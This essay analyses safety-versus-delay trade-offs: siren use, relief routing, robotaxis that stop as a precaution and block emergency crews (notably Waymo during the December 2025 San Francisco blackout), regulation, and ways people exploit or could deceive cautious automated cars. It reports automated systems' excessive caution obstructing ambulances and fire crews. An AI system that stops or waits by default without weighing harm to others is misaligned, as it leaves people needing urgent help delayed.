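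The US Fire Administration's *New Guidance on Emergency Medical Services Use of Lights and Siren* (2024) stated that lights and sirens do not save a clinically significant amount of time and are associated with more crashes. This is sensible advice for ordinary calls, but it doesn't show that sirens kill more people than they save. Suppose one ambulance crash in 100 kills somebody (an invented figure). The ten extra crashes per 100,000 journeys to hospital would then cause about one death per million journeys. Sirens would save lives on balance if they improved the average patient's chance of survival by more than one in a million, and no study of patients is large enough to detect so small a benefit. Counting injuries to crews, and crashes that a passing ambulance causes among other vehicles, would raise this threshold, perhaps several times over.

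The best policy is therefore to use the siren when a few minutes are likely to matter to the patient. Watanabe and colleagues found that ambulance crews already do this on the way to hospital, once they have seen the patient. Crews used lights and sirens on 23% of those journeys, compared with 77% of journeys to the scene.

### Relief supplies and the cost of waiting

After a disaster, many people wait at once, and usually nobody knows exactly when a lack of water or medicine will start to kill them. A planner who routes the trucks in the usual commercial way, to keep fuel and driving time low, can leave some of them waiting far too long. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, propose minimising a different total:

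**social cost = logistic cost + deprivation cost**

*Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) includes both logistic and deprivation costs in its models for distributing supplies after a disaster. Logistic cost is the cost of moving the supplies. Deprivation cost is a money value for the suffering of people who lack something they need. It rises the longer they go without, and models usually make it rise faster and faster, because a second day without water is much worse than the first.

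This can change a route, as in the case of one truck that has to take water to two villages of 100 people each. Village A has just run out, while village B ran out 48 hours ago. The drive takes one hour from the depot to A, three hours from the depot to B, and three hours between the villages. In this example, each person's deprivation cost is the square of the number of hours they have gone without water.

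| Route | Driving time to the last village | Further waiting, in person-hours | Deprivation cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 hours | 500 | 270,500 |
| B, then A | 6 hours | 900 | 263,700 |

Going to A first is faster and causes less further waiting, but going to B first causes less deprivation, because B has already gone so long without water that another hour there is much worse than an hour in A. A villager's first hour without water adds one point, while the 49th adds 97. With these distances, the truck should go to B first whenever B has been dry for more than 14 hours. If every hour added the same number of points, B's earlier wait would make no difference, and the truck should always go to A first.

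The longer route also costs more. If the truck and driver cost $100 an hour, the two extra hours cost $200. Going to B first is then justified if preventing a point of deprivation is worth more than about three cents. A relief agency could avoid setting that price by minimising deprivation first and using logistic cost only to break ties, but then it would use any amount of fuel to save one person a few minutes of thirst.

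A rule that counted only crash deaths would favour A first, because that route involves less driving, but it would rank keeping the truck at the depot even higher.

The example's result depends on the curve, and a square is only a convenient guess. If people start to die on the third day, the cost should climb steeply shortly before then, and a planner with good medical information should use the probability of death directly. Researchers can also estimate the curve from people's choices, as Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues do in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*. Differences in wealth can distort this estimate, because a poor family can offer less for water than a rich one, however thirsty it is. Unless the planner uses the same curve for everyone, the truck may go first to the village that could pay the most.

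## Can a car that stops to be safe cost lives elsewhere?

An ambulance crew that gains two minutes with its siren can lose far more if a stopped car is blocking the street. Several robotaxis have done this, some after stopping as a precaution. Engineers design automated vehicles to stop or pull over when they cannot safely continue, for example because a sensor has failed or the road ahead has flooded. This stopped state is called a minimal risk condition.

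The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines the condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the definition covers no other risks.

### Why stopping looks safest

A stationary car can't run anybody over, and if another driver hits it from behind, that driver is usually at fault. A planner that counts only the car's own collisions will therefore nearly always rate stopping as the best response to uncertainty.

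Suppose a car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed. In this invented example, crossing at once causes one death in 10 million crossings, and waiting for a remote worker to check the scene reduces that to one in 50 million. If only crash deaths count, the car should wait, even if the check takes an hour. If people's time also counts, the wait has a limit. At the official American rate of 628,000 hours per life, the lower risk justifies a delay of about three minutes if only one passenger is affected, but only 16 seconds if ten other people are stuck behind the car.

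Neither calculation includes emergencies. A stopped car can hold up an ambulance or trap a fire engine in its station, and firefighters can't do their own work while they are moving the car. A life-count rule leaves out any resulting deaths because they are indirect effects of the decision to stop.

Where the car stops also matters. Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the standard, a "level 4" car must be able to reach that condition without human help, while a "level 3" car can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

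### Cruise's pull-over in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

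Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is usually right after a minor side collision, because it gets the car out of traffic. It was dangerous here because the routine did not allow for a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, officials said, the company had not told them about the dragging.

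### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

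The number of cars that stalled is not public, but it can't be more than 829, the number Waymo says drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they probably counted stops as cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops.

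The city gave the commission its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars had little trouble crossing |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo to let other crews through |
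| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and the answers slowed down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out. A disabled Waymo blocked its way, and it arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asked Waymo to move a car that was blocking a crew on its way to another fire |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher was still on hold about that car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service |
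| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city of problem cars reached their peak |

The cars also took up responders' time. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials said one dispatcher had waited 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls from the public than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself and asked him to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

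Waymo and the city disagree about how much the cars obstructed emergency crews. In January, Waymo's representative told the commission that it had happened in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand. The city recorded at least four incidents in which responders moved cars, and thinks there were more because its staff were too busy to write everything down. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but admits that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

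### Why the requests piled up

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). They had worked well in smaller power cuts, but this one produced so many at once that the remote staff fell behind.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A car that asks for help at that point will wait 15 minutes. KQED reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, although the company told the city that it can bring in more when demand rises.

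Stopped cars can also make the queue worse. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means working out which car should move first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggested that a wider failure could cut off mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to ask for help.

Phil Koopman, the engineering professor who doubts some of Waymo's safety figures, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Suspending it then would have kept more cars from getting stuck, but the reports peaked after Waymo did suspend service, because cancelling rides doesn't move a car already blocking a junction. The software's design mattered too, because it left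 cars blocking the road when there were too few staff to help them.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and accepted responsibility for the poor communication. It has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark an area as having no power so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. More cars will therefore cross without a human check. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without incident. That is encouraging, but 7,000 safe crossings are compatible with a true rate of one incident in about 2,300, so they can't show how often a fatal crash would happen.

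### Austin and the federal warning

On 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. By the end of that month, first responders had needed to take control of a Waymo in at least six emergencies. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, which cites a TechCrunch investigation for that count, also reports that in June an officer had to move another Waymo to clear the way to a gas explosion at a block of flats.

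The cars can take up police time even when they aren't blocking a road. SFist, summarising a CNN investigation, reports that San Francisco police are often called to stalled robotaxis, and that Waymo has requested welfare checks on passengers who turned out to be drunk and asleep. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it has cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

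On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator rejected in advance the excuse that these are rare "edge cases" and told the companies to present their solutions at meetings that month. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is not a binding rule. It names no company and sets no standard for cars to meet.

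NHTSA has since taken several steps, but none yet requires a car to get out of an ambulance's way. On 30 July it opened a public consultation on new guidance, covering emergency crews and remote assistance among other things, and announced work on a national performance standard. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued. In October the agency proposed a standard for turquoise lamps that would help police and firefighters recognise a driverless car. Manufacturers could choose whether to fit the lamps, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

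A bill in Congress from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further. It would create a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and a federal process for ordering driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. Companies would have two minutes to comply with an order and would face civil penalties if they didn't.

### New rules in California and Texas

California already has rules like these. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The Department of Motor Vehicles put the same limit in regulations it adopted in April 2026. Those regulations also let police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the company, and companies can face penalties if their cars drive through an active emergency zone, as CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported.

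Local officials can now also set an electronic exclusion zone by marking an area on a digital map and sending it to the companies, whose cars must then leave and stay out. Infobae's *California permitirá multas de hasta USD 250.000 a empresas de vehículos autónomos* (2026) gives the time limit for leaving as two minutes. In December, the city only asked companies, in two messages, to avoid the area around a fire, and a Waymo still blocked one of the crews.

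Another California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that companies must also provide stronger operator support from 2028. The 30-minute limit is very generous, since a patient in cardiac arrest can die in far less time. Of the three obstructions in the fire department's records from the power cut, only the ambulance's 40-minute delay was clearly long enough for a fine.

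Texas tightened its rules in June 2026, after robotaxis blocked first responders there. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan could help in a power cut if it specifies when staff should suspend the service and how they should move cars that have already stopped.

There is little evidence yet that any of these rules work. On 14 September, an empty Waymo got into a standoff with a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway in Austin, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). On 6 November, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so officers could clear debris. The officers had to block it with their vehicles, as Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reported.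 A faster hotline wouldn't have prevented either incident, because both cars had first failed to respond correctly to what was in front of them.

Regulators can't tell from two incidents whether obstruction is becoming more or less common. They would need to compare the number and length of blockages per million miles before and after the rules took effect. California now requires companies to report when a car becomes immobile, which should help. But Waymo still treats most of its data on stops as confidential, and released the figures for the power cut only as an exception.

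### Has a blocked response killed anyone?

No public investigation appears to have reliably traced a death to a robotaxi that blocked an emergency crew. San Francisco didn't mention any deaths in its account of the power cut, even in connection with the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

The best-known claim dates from August 2023, when a pedestrian in San Francisco died in hospital after a bus hit him. The city's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance and contributed to a poor outcome. Cruise replied that one of its cars had soon driven away, that traffic could pass the other on the right, and that the ambulance had left as soon as the patient was on board. The man had severe injuries and might have died even without a delay.

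The lack of a proven death is weak evidence that the blockages are harmless. If one delayed emergency in 300 leads to an extra death, a hundred delays would probably produce none, and investigators would struggle to identify one if it happened. It would also help to know how often human drivers block ambulances, though a driver can usually respond when a firefighter shouts at them to move.

### How many delays cancel a prevented crash?

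The harm from stopped cars could still be small compared with the benefit of fewer crashes. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars in the city had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Each avoided crash also leaves an ambulance free for somebody else.

A rough estimate needs some assumptions. Suppose one serious crash in ten kills somebody, so that preventing 100 of them saves ten lives. Suppose also that minutes matter in 7% of delayed emergencies, roughly the share of ambulance calls in the earlier study in which crews gave a potentially life-saving treatment. If each minute of delay adds *m* to the risk of death in those cases, and the average delay is *t* minutes, the number of delayed emergencies that would cancel the ten lives saved is:

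**10 ÷ (0.07 × m × t)**

The table gives the results for three values of *m*, in percentage points per minute.

| Average delay | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 71,000 | 14,000 | 3,600 |
| 10 minutes | 14,000 | 2,900 | 710 |
| 40 minutes | 3,600 | 710 | 180 |

The value of *m* is uncertain and varies between patients. The earlier Spanish study of road accidents would imply about 0.25 for a patient who has a 5% chance of dying when help is prompt, and the value for a cardiac arrest would be much higher. But even in the bottom right of the table, it would take 180 ambulance delays as long as the one in San Francisco to offset the benefit of preventing 100 crashes. Far fewer such delays are known, though many probably go unrecorded. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, its cars have very likely prevented more harm than they have caused by blocking emergency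 crews.

That doesn't justify every stop, because a company could change how its cars behave in a power cut and still keep the benefit of fewer crashes. The fire department recorded three obstructions on a day when Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops, or one for every 531 stops. If each obstruction caused a ten-minute delay and *m* was 0.5, the stops caused an average of 6.6 deaths per million. Stopping was worthwhile only if crossing without confirmation was more dangerous than that. An average American driver runs the same risk of a fatal crash over about 530 miles, and crossing one dark junction slowly is surely safer than driving that far. On an ordinary day, a car gets confirmation quickly and rarely has an ambulance behind it, so asking is much easier to defend.

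A larger disaster could also change the balance. Koopman asked what would have happened if the power cut had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Suppose they delayed 500 emergencies by 20 minutes each, and minutes mattered in 30% of them because more people were trapped or badly hurt. With *m* at 0.5, the delays would cause 15 deaths in a day, cancelling the benefit of 150 prevented crashes. San Francisco has asked regulators to make every company write an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and test it with the city before a disaster. For a fleet of thousands, such a plan could save more lives than any improvement in how a single car decides when to stop.

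## What happens when the choice repeats and people know the rule?

A life-count rule can save lives in each emergency and still lead to more deaths over a long series of them. *The Social Impact of Trolley Problems*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a repeating trolley case. On the first day, a villain has tied five people to the main track, and a stranger is walking along the other. A passer-by diverts the train, which kills the stranger. The next day, the villain has tied down the same five people, and a different stranger is on the other track. The passer-by counts only the lives at risk at that moment, so he or she diverts the train again. This happens every day until only the five, the villain and the passer-by are left.

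### What the repeated trolley proves

Whether the passer-by chose badly depends on what the villain would have done if the five had died. If the villain would have stopped, only those five die when the train is never diverted, whereas diverting it kills one person a day and so has killed more people by the sixth day. If he would have tied down five new people every day, diverting saves four lives a day for as long as he is free. The post's writer, a software architect, blames the passer-by for more deaths than the villain, but that is fair only if the villain would have stopped.

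Even then, the passer-by can't know on the first day how long the danger will last. If the police have a chance *q* of catching the villain after each death, diverting every time kills an average of 1 ÷ *q* people, which is two if *q* is one in two and ten if it is one in ten. Diverting is better than letting the five die only if *q* is above one in five.

The writer concludes that people should catch the villain and guard the track, rather than look for the right way to use the switch. In another example from the post, a child falls through a hole in the roof of a road tunnel, just in front of a self-driving car. The writer thinks the car should brake, even though it will still kill the child, and that investigators should then find out why the hole was there. If the car instead swerved into a barrier and killed its passenger, people could ignore the hole and another child might fall through.

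Someone should certainly remove the source of the danger, but the passer-by can divert the train and then call the police. Saving the five conflicts with removing the danger only if it makes other people slower to act. Suppose the villain ties down five new people a day, and the police would catch him after ten days if all five died each time, for a total of 50 deaths. Now suppose the passer-by diverts the train each day, so that one person dies instead of five, and the police treat the case as less urgent. More people die in total only if the police take longer than 50 days to catch him. In general, a rule that turns five deaths into one leads to more deaths overall if it makes the danger last more than five times as long.

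A delay that long is unlikely where investigators take single deaths seriously, as the NTSB did after Elaine Herzberg's death. Most road deaths get much less attention. A company could reduce the risk by recording every time its cars used the rule and investigating each case as if all five people had died.

### Penalising the careful

The villain in this story doesn't need to know how the passer-by decides, but a known rule can also do harm by changing how ordinary people behave. In the best-known case, Goodall's pair of motorcyclists, the car hits the one wearing a helmet. Patrick Lin, who also discussed the case, thought this was unfair and bad policy, since riders might stop wearing helmets to make the car less likely to choose them.

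A strict life-count rule would treat the two riders as a tie, since each is one person. The problem appears when designers switch to expected harm, which is otherwise the better measure.

Invented figures for cyclists illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose 10 million cyclists wear helmets, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash each year, and a helmet lowers the chance of dying in such a crash from 30% to 20%. Helmets then save 100 lives a year. Suppose also that cars face 11 choices a year between hitting a cyclist with a helmet and one without, the same number as the earlier guess for five-against-one choices. Always hitting the cyclist with the helmet would save 1.1 lives a year, because 2.2 people would die instead of the 3.3 who would die if cars always hit the one without.

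For the cyclists, helmets prevent about 45 times as many deaths as they attract, so anyone who does this calculation will keep wearing one. But if just 1.1% of them took their helmets off, the extra deaths would cancel the lives saved. No rider is yet known to have done this. Designers could remove the incentive by leaving helmets out of the harm estimate, just as Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and sex. In this example, that would lead to at most about one more death a year.

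### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

Pedestrians meet cars every day, so they have far more chances to take advantage of a cautious one. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives invented payoffs for this game in seconds lost, with the pedestrian's loss listed first and the car's second. Whoever gives way loses five seconds, and a collision counts as losing a million.

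| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 | 0 and 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Millard-Ball says that with human drivers, pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. With these figures, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of the driver failing to stop is below 1 in 200,000.

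If the pedestrian knows the car will always stop, only the right-hand column matters. She loses five seconds if she waits and nothing if she crosses, so she crosses every time. A car with a life-count rule is an extreme case, because the rule gives no weight to delay and the car will wait as long as people keep stepping out.

Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan in 2050 with traffic at a standstill, pedestrians crossing wherever they liked, and children elsewhere playing basketball in the street. He thought cities might respond by fencing off pavements or redesigning their centres for walking.

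The rule's main harm is delay. It doesn't necessarily increase deaths, because slower traffic usually kills fewer people. But it could do so if ambulances got stuck in the queues, if passengers went back to human-driven cars, or if pedestrians got used to cars that stop and stepped in front of one that didn't.

One possible remedy is to keep pedestrians unsure whether a car will stop. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, model a fleet in which some cars put people outside first and others put their passengers first. Only the first kind stops for somebody who steps out, and pedestrians can't tell which kind is coming. Let *a* be the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, *c* from crossing safely and *e* from waiting. Crossing is worthwhile only if the share of cars that stop is at least:

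**(e − a) ÷ (c − a)**

With the figures in the table, this is (−5 + 1,000,000) ÷ (0 + 1,000,000), or 99.9995%. One car in 200,000 that refuses to stop is therefore enough to make a rational pedestrian wait. In Yoo and Slavkovik's model, these cars are what deter exploitation, although Yoo and Slavkovik credit the cars that yield. If the deterrent failed and everyone stepped out anyway, cars would hit five people a day in a city with a million of these encounters daily.

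A threat milder than a collision may be enough. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) suggest that a car could impose a smaller penalty, such as coming uncomfortably close. Suppose a car creeps forward one in ten times that a pedestrian steps out, and the fright is as bad for her as losing a minute. Stepping out is then as bad, on average, as losing six seconds, which is worse than the five-second wait.

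### What people have done so far

Most of the evidence that people exploit cautious machines comes from models, surveys and laboratory games. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, in which people behaved more selfishly and tried to exploit them. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea, who reported a stronger intention to bully automated cars than to bully human drivers. Because answering a questionnaire carries no risk of a collision, these stated intentions may exaggerate what people would do in traffic.

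*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 volunteers each crossed the path of a real self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps so that they also moved slowly. When the vehicle and a volunteer were on course to collide, the vehicle's software repeatedly chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to choose half speed as they got closer, but was never certain to.

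In these conflicts, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time. A safety operator on board had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection.

The volunteers behaved as though a collision were no worse than losing three seconds. We can learn little about real traffic from this, because a vehicle moving that slowly was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Soni and Fox also think people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss as much as a collision. But the emergency stops support part of Millard-Ball's argument, since confidence that the vehicle would stop led some people to act more assertively.

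The evidence that individuals exploit the cars on real streets is mostly anecdotal. An Austin driver said in a video that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs out of turn because she knows they will stop, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) quotes a robotaxi passenger who said other cars "dare to cut in front of it". *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes field observations of people casually opening the food compartments of delivery robots parked outside restaurants.

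Waymo's own response is stronger evidence that constant yielding causes problems. When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other go first every time, as the reporter Katherine Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Waymo has since made its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a manager at the company, told Bindley that it needed this change to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He didn't say how much of the disruption came from people taking advantage of the cars.

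The change made some people uneasy. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at the time of her article, and 94% fewer in the more recent figures cited above. Both figures include miles driven before the change, so they can't isolate its effect, but they show no obvious decline in safety.

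The gridlock Millard-Ball described hasn't happened in San Francisco, despite its many robotaxis, probably in part because pedestrians still fear being hit. Most cars there have human drivers, and even an automated car can't always stop in time, as the crash in Santa Monica showed. At the official American rate of 628,000 hours per life, saving five seconds is worth an added risk of death of at most about 1 in 450 million. No car has driven enough to prove that it is that reliable.

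### Blocking or deceiving a car

Some people have stopped self-driving cars on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting objects on their bonnets. In 2024, two men there stood in front of a Waymo and trapped a woman inside while they asked for her phone number. Few human drivers would have run the men over either, but a driver might have reversed or edged forward.

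A life-count rule could make deceiving a car much more dangerous. If someone tricks a car that only brakes, it stops. If a car is willing to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger group, someone could kill the passenger by making the car detect a group that isn't there. *The Social Impact of Trolley Problems* raises this possibility, although no such attack appears to have happened.

The software could also make this mistake without anyone deceiving it. Uber's test cars detected imaginary hazards often enough for the company to delay emergency braking. By the earlier estimate, the rule would save 44 lives a year in the United States, so 44 deaths a year from false alarms or deception would cancel the benefit. That is one death every 75 billion miles, a distance about 340 times the 220 million miles in Waymo's safety figures.

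No company could test its cars long enough to show that they make this mistake so rarely. This is a strong argument against any rule that lets a car deliberately steer into someone or sacrifice its passenger, even if nobody tries to exploit the rule. A false alarm that only makes the car brake can still cause a crash, but it is far less likely to kill.

The law can deter some abuse. At the federal value of time, the five seconds that a pedestrian saves by stepping out are worth about three cents. A $100 fine would outweigh that if the police caught more than one in 3,300 offenders, and the cars' cameras would help identify them. Penalties change the payoffs, and *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) includes a game with modified payoffs in which a cyclist does better by yielding, whatever the car does.

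Fines are less useful when the behaviour is legal. In Britain, people may cross most roads wherever they like, and a pedestrian who uses her right of way isn't abusing anything. With drivers, better communication may help. *无信控路口人驾车对自动驾驶车的欺凌行为分析* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) studied drivers' intention to bully automated cars at junctions without traffic lights and found that messages between vehicles reduced it.

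### When one swerve creates the next dilemma

A car that saves the larger number can also leave another car with a worse choice. A reader's comment under *The Social Impact of Trolley Problems* describes a car that swerves to hit one person instead of five. An oncoming car must then either collide with eight people or swerve and kill five. If both cars follow the life-count rule, six people die, one more than if the first car had gone straight.

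The first swerve saves four lives. If it has a probability *c* of creating a second choice in which at least *k* people die, the swerve backfires when *c* × *k* is greater than 4. If *k* is 5, the second choice has to be more than 80% likely. If the first choice is two against one, the swerve saves only one life, and the threshold for the same *k* falls to 20%.

These chains are hypothetical so far, and nobody appears to have documented one involving two automated cars. A planner can allow for short chains by predicting how other road users will react and counting the deaths that might follow. Berkey's example of the SUV and the oncoming truck works this way. But planners predict only a few seconds ahead, and each further reaction is harder to predict.

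Two people trying to save the larger number can also cancel out each other's actions. In another example from the post, the tram driver has switched the tram away from the five people and plans to warn the person on the other track with the horn. A bystander who doesn't know this throws the switch and sends the tram back towards the five. Cars could avoid similar mistakes by broadcasting their planned moves to each other, or by braking in their own lanes, which other drivers can predict more easily than a swerve.

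### Can people exploit a rule they don't know?

People can learn how a self-driving car treats pedestrians by watching it, without reading its code. The driver in Austin knew that Waymos would wait for her, and after a single crossing the pedestrian in San Francisco guessed that the programming had changed. Nobody could learn a crash rule this way, because the emergencies it covers are so rare. Cyclists would probably hear about a preference for hitting riders who wear helmets only if a company, a court or a journalist made it public.

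Keeping the rule secret would prevent some of these responses, but a single investigation could reveal it. False rumours could also do harm, because a cyclist who believes that cars target riders with helmets has a reason to take hers off even if she is wrong. Secrecy denies people a say in a rule that might get them killed.

Yoo and Slavkovik want manufacturers to advertise the principles their cars follow. In their model, pedestrians know that the fleet contains two kinds of car, but the deterrent still works because they can't tell which kind is approaching. A rule that ignores helmets is simpler, since it gives cyclists nothing to exploit even if everyone knows it.

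## Can delays imposed for safety cause deaths on other kinds of transport?

If a railway slows its trains after a crash, some passengers will drive instead, and driving is usually more dangerous. This is an example of risk displacement, in which a safety measure reduces deaths on one transport network but adds delay or cost that pushes some travellers onto another, where deaths rise. The railway's statistics still improve because they don't include former passengers who die in cars.

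### The break-even point

Suppose a measure prevents *S* deaths a year on the first network and moves *N* trips a year to a second one. If the risk of death per trip is *r₁* on the first network and *r₂* on the second, total deaths rise when:

**N × (r₂ − r₁) > S**

*Interactions Between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain* (Evans and Addison, 2009) estimates, from travel surveys and accident records up to 2003, that a billion average rail journeys lead to 82 deaths and a billion car journeys of the same length lead to 180. Moving a billion journeys from rail to car would therefore add 98 deaths. A rail safety measure that prevents one death a year would cause more deaths than it prevents if it moved more than 10.2 million journeys a year to cars, which is about 1% of the journeys people made by train each year.

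Per kilometre, a car was about ten times as dangerous to its occupants as a train, but the ratio per journey was only 2.2. This is because most rail passengers walk to and from the station, while people who drive mostly avoid that walk. Walking accounted for 65% of a rail traveller's own risk of death from door to door, and the railway for only 21%.

The 98 may be a slight underestimate. The rail total includes about 20 deaths per billion journeys among people who aren't passengers, such as those hit at level crossings. The trains will still run with fewer passengers, so people outside them will still be at risk. Leaving these deaths out raises the difference to 118 and lowers the break-even point to about 8.5 million journeys.

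Evans and Addison also modelled how passengers respond to higher fares. A 0.5% rise would move about 1.5 million journeys a year to cars, and a 5% rise about 15 million. At 98 deaths per billion journeys, these shifts would cause about 0.15 and 1.5 extra deaths a year, respectively. They conclude that the extra road deaths are small compared with the benefits of most sensible rail safety measures, but may be about as large as the benefits of very expensive ones.

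### Hatfield, 2000

On 17 October 2000, a train from London to Leeds derailed at 185 km/h near Hatfield, killing four people, according to Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash*. A cracked rail had apparently broken. Railtrack, which owned the track, feared that many other rails had the same fault. Two days later it imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions, Railway Gazette reported. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* says the restrictions eventually covered nearly 2,000 sites and calls the response disproportionate to the risk.

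The BBC reported an estimate in The Economist that the resulting growth in road traffic would probably cause five extra deaths and 75 serious injuries. Rail passenger numbers had fallen by almost half, and the accident rate per kilometre was 12 times higher on the roads. But the number of extra deaths depends on how many of the missing passengers drove, rather than staying at home or taking a coach. Some would probably have stopped taking the train even without the delays, because the crash had frightened them.

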